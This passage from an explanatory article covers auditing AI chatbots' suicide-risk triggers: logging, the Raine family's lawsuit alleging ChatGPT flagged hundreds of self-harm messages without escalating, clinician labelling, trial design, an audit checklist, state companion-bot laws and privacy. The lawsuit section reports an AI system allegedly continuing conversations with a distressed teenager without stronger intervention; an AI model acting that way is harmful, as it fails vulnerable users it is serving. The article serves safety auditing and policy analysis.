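When a trigger fails, the company needs to know which part failed. The language model may have missed a sign, the total may have fallen short of the threshold, or the total may have reached it without anything happening. To tell which, the company has to log each sign, the total, the threshold in force, the model version and the action that followed. The log should also record whether the user saw the notice. For example, if Claude's banner stays hidden because it appeared an hour earlier, a log of scores alone would make the second flag look as if it led to help.

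A lawsuit against OpenAI alleges a failure of the third kind on a large scale. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT for months, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message he sent and flagged 377 for self-harm. They say that 181 of these scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. They also allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him. Ostrovsky (2025) reported that the parents also accuse OpenAI, in the amended complaint, of relaxing its safeguards in the months before his death.

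OpenAI told the court that Adam Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said he had told ChatGPT about years of suicidal thoughts that began before he used it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* adds that the company named misuse of ChatGPT as a possible cause. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint included selected parts of his chats that need more context.

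The case is unresolved. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a court had combined similar lawsuits into a single California proceeding. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that the families were still litigating in December.

Both sides' numbers could be right. ChatGPT may have suggested help more than 100 times while the flags kept rising and nothing stronger followed. If so, the problem was mainly that the response didn't change as the evidence built up. A crude additive rule, such as human review after ten flagged messages in a week, would have triggered well before April, based on the complaint's figures. Whether the rule would be good depends on how many other users, including novelists, send ten flagged messages a week, and OpenAI hasn't published that number.

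The Raines also allege that the last photograph their son sent, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm. A rule that counted earlier flags wouldn't have depended on that one score.

The complaint cites OpenAI's documentation for the claim that the moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy means very little for content this rare. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, so a tool that never flagged anything would be about 99.95% accurate.

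### What a score makes visible

An additive score makes part of an audit much easier. If the company has recorded the signs found in each conversation, it can work out in seconds when the score would have triggered an intervention with a different cut-off, different weights or one sign fewer. With an LLM judge, the company can use the logged ratings to test a different cut-off, but to find out how the judge would have treated a suicide plan under new instructions, it has to run the judge on all the conversations again.

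The log doesn't show whether the language model read the signs correctly. An entry of "plan: 0" looks the same whether the user had no plan, never mentioned one, or mentioned one that the model missed. The total can therefore be wrong even when the points are added correctly, and the tidy record may give a reviewer too much confidence in the score.

Readings can also change from one run to the next. In the September audit of Ash, 318 of the 576 flagged conversations (55%) got a flag in only one or two of the judge's four runs, even though the transcript and instructions were the same each time. A model filling in a checklist could be just as inconsistent about borderline signs, and a log of a single run would not show it.

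Clinicians should therefore mark the signs themselves in a sample of conversations, without seeing the model's answers. The company can then calculate the model's sensitivity and false alarms for each sign. It should also run the model several times on the same sample to see which signs the model reads inconsistently.

### When help makes a correct flag look false

Suppose a trigger flags 1,000 users, 100 of whom would attempt suicide in the next month if nobody helped them. Its predictive value is 10%. If flagging these users leads to help that prevents 30 of the attempts, only 70 users attempt suicide, and the predictive value appears to be 7%. If the help prevented all 100 attempts, every flag would look like a false alarm.

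The damage gets worse if the company refits the weights to these outcomes. Users who state a plan get the most help, so a stated plan may look less dangerous than it is and get a lower weight in the next version.

Labelling the user's current state instead of a later event avoids most of this, if clinicians read only the part of the conversation before the flag. If they read on, they may see that the user calmed down after the assistant's reply, or dropped the subject when a banner appeared, and decide there was no crisis.

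To learn whether the help works, the company needs a comparison group. In a trial, it could randomly choose which users with weak signs see a notice. In a staggered rollout, it could turn on a new notice for a random tenth of accounts each week until every account has it, using the accounts still waiting as the comparison. The trigger has to run on the waiting accounts too, without showing the notice, to identify comparable users.

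The outcome also has to be one that the company can measure in both groups. Clicks on the notice won't do, because the comparison group has nothing to click on, but a short survey or the user's state in later conversations might. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, each group needs about

7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

true cases. If 16% of users in crisis seek help without the notice and 20% with it, that comes to about 1,450. At a rate of 0.15%, it would take about two million users to supply both groups, and more if many of them didn't answer the survey. Suicide deaths are far too rare to serve as the outcome.

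Withholding help from someone who has stated a plan would be wrong, and state laws that require a crisis referral probably forbid it. A company can still compare two versions of the help for those users. It can limit comparisons between showing a notice and showing none to users whose signs are so weak that most assistants wouldn't react to them.

### An audit checklist

The intervals below are suggestions. A company with few users would need longer ones to collect enough cases.

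| Check | When | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Match flags to actions | Daily, by software | Every flag without an action, and the reason |
| Label flagged, near-threshold and unflagged conversations | Monthly | Sensitivity and predictive value, with margins of error and the number of true cases |
| Have clinicians mark the signs | Every three months | Misses and false readings for each sign |
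| Compare groups | Every three months | False alarms per 10,000 non-cases by language, age group and type of use |
| Replay stored, labelled conversations | Before each change to the model or its instructions | Signs that appear or disappear |
| Label a fresh sample | Within weeks of each change | The same figures as in the monthly check |
| Follow up outside reports | As they arrive | Whether the trigger fired in cases that users, families or helplines report |

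The comparison between groups uses the share of non-crisis conversations that set off the notice, because predictive value also depends on how common crises are in each group. If the notice appears in 40 of every 10,000 non-crisis conversations in English and 120 of every 10,000 in Portuguese, Portuguese speakers see needless notices three times as often, even if the predictive value is the same in both languages.

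Replaying old conversations is quick, but it can't show how users respond to a new model. People may confide more in a warmer assistant, for example, which would change both the signs and the base rate, so the company also needs a fresh sample after each change. It should keep the judge the same when the assistant changes, as Stamatis and colleagues did between their two batches, because if both change at once, nobody can tell which caused a difference.

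### What state laws require

Few of these checks are legal requirements. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws passed by twelve US states. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help. Most cover only humanlike chatbots that keep up a relationship with the user, but five cover any bot that simulates human conversation.

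California's SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", according to the text published by LegiScan. This requirement is in the section on annual reports, and the law sets no maximum error rate for a method. A company could argue that SAD PERSONS qualifies because researchers have studied it for decades, even though much of their evidence shows that it doesn't work.

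The referral figures in the annual reports will count notifications rather than people, according to a summary by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). If ChatGPT's suggestions to Adam Raine had all been crisis referrals, he alone would have added more than 100 to the total. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the data online, without personal information.

An earlier draft of the California bill required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and to undergo regular independent audits, with a public summary, according to a California Legislature analysis. The California Assembly privacy committee described the same audits. A later Legislature analysis lists referrals in place of detections and no longer mentions audits. With both counts, the public could have seen whether detections greatly outnumbered referrals, which would suggest that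 operators were flagging users without acting.

Oregon will also collect referral data. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* argues that the data will let the state measure the law's real-world impact. Referral counts alone can't do that, because they could rise if more people use chatbots, more users are in distress or a company makes its trigger more sensitive.

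Oregon's rules on repeated warning signs look more promising. Oregon, Colorado and Georgia all require a procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Tobey and colleagues report that an Oregon operator must draw on clinical expertise to decide what else the AI should do when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after getting crisis resources. To comply, a company has to keep some kind of count, so a simple score over time may become common for legal reasons.

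California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, a law named after Adam Raine that OpenAI supported. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that an operator must alert the parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm by a minor, and could be liable if it fails to act. Alerting parents is a drastic intervention, and if a company based it on the trigger whose flags are right 12% of the time, about seven of every eight alerts would be false. A company could avoid that by using a separate, narrower trigger. It could also avoid the duty by detecting less, which only a check of unflagged conversations would reveal.

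The laws let companies set the thresholds. Hanson notes that none of them specifies when a chatbot must end a conversation, and that a detector that misses indirect statements will make the public reports inaccurate. In one test she describes, a user mentioned wondering about death, and the chatbot treated the remark as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington let individuals sue, so courts may decide what counts as adequate detection.

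### Privacy and outside access

Auditors have to read some of the most private things users write. Asking for consent, as Slingshot AI did, respects users' wishes but can skew the sample, because people hiding a crisis may be the least likely to agree. Hanson raises the same concern about Vermont's law, which lets people withdraw consent to the use of sensitive data.

The log is sensitive even without the conversations. An entry marking a user as hopeless is an inference about their mental health, and Washington and Connecticut restrict the use of such inferences. Removing names doesn't fully protect users, because distinctive details can still identify them. Removing those details as well takes away context that clinicians need to judge the case.

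A company can limit the exposure of users' data by storing logs separately from account details, deleting most of them after a few weeks and letting clinicians see only the messages they have to label. It will need to keep a small labelled set for longer to test new models, and it should ask users for permission to do so.

Outside auditors don't need copies of the conversations. They could choose the random sample themselves, so that the company can't leave out embarrassing cases, have independent clinicians label it on the company's own systems, and take away only the totals. They would still have to trust the company to give them access to all its conversations, though they could check this by comparing the number of conversations with other usage records.

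According to Saltz and Leibowicz, the industry has not agreed on how to protect privacy while reporting results. Privacy is hardest to protect in small groups. If a company reports that two teenagers in a rural area set off an alert last month, their neighbors may be able to guess who they are. Merging small groups or reporting over a longer period would protect them, but it would also take longer to notice that a trigger was failing those users.
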